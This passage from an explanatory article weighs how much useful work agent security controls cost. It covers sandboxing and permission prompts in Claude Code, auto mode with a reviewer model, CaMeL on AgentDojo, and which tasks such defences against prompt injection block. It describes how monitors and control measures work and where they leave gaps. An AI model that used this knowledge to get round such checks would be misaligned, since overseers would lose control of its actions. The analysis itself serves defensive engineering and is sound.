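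GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model might lose less work. But the problem isn't limited to these eight. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences published up to October 2025 and judged that 34 of the designs couldn't handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

### Fewer interruptions inside a sandbox

Sandboxing is the best evidence that controls need not reduce useful work. Before Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, the agent asked the user for permission to run most commands. With the sandbox on, it could run commands inside the boundary without asking, and it asked only when a command needed something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

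This is the company's own figure for its own product, and it measures interruptions, not finished work. The reduction is still plausible, since most commands in a coding session only read files, edit the project or run its tests. Fewer interruptions may also help security, because testers hired by Anthropic rejected fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests increased. The delay is small, since a hosted sandbox can start, run and stop in about half a second.

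The savings shrink when a task needs access to more than the project folder. Anthropic acknowledges that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation, so someone has to configure an exception or approve the request.

Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, needs less configuration. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Customers chose whether to use it, so part of the difference may be because busier programmers were more likely to turn it on.

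### Which tasks lose little and which lose much

Controls prevent little useful work when the user chooses the action in advance, or when the agent needs only a few numbers or choices from untrusted text. Examples include replying to a named person, charting deliveries and finding a meeting time. Even CaMeL, one of the strictest designs, lowered a strong model's task completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by only seven percentage points, though it used nearly three times as many tokens in another test.

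The controls prevent a lot of useful work when a stranger's text has to determine the next step. Developers can still automate some of these tasks because the step is predictable. For the one-time code, they could write an ordinary function that accepts a code only from the shop's verified address and passes it straight to the payment page. They can't do this for a bug or complaint that nobody foresaw, so the company has to accept fewer completed tasks, use a defence without a guarantee, or have a person check the result.

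The share of a company's work that falls into this second group is unknown. Open-ended tasks make up 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and all 60 of AgentDyn's, but researchers chose those proportions, and neither benchmark is a sample of real employee requests.

The experiments count completed tasks, tokens and seconds, but not the hours developers spend writing and maintaining policies, such as adding rules for a new tool or finding out why existing rules block new work. Wang and colleagues leave open whether ordinary users can write a good policy. A company can estimate its losses by replaying a month of old tickets through the monitor in a test environment, then counting how many legitimate ones it blocks and measuring how long the rules take to fix.
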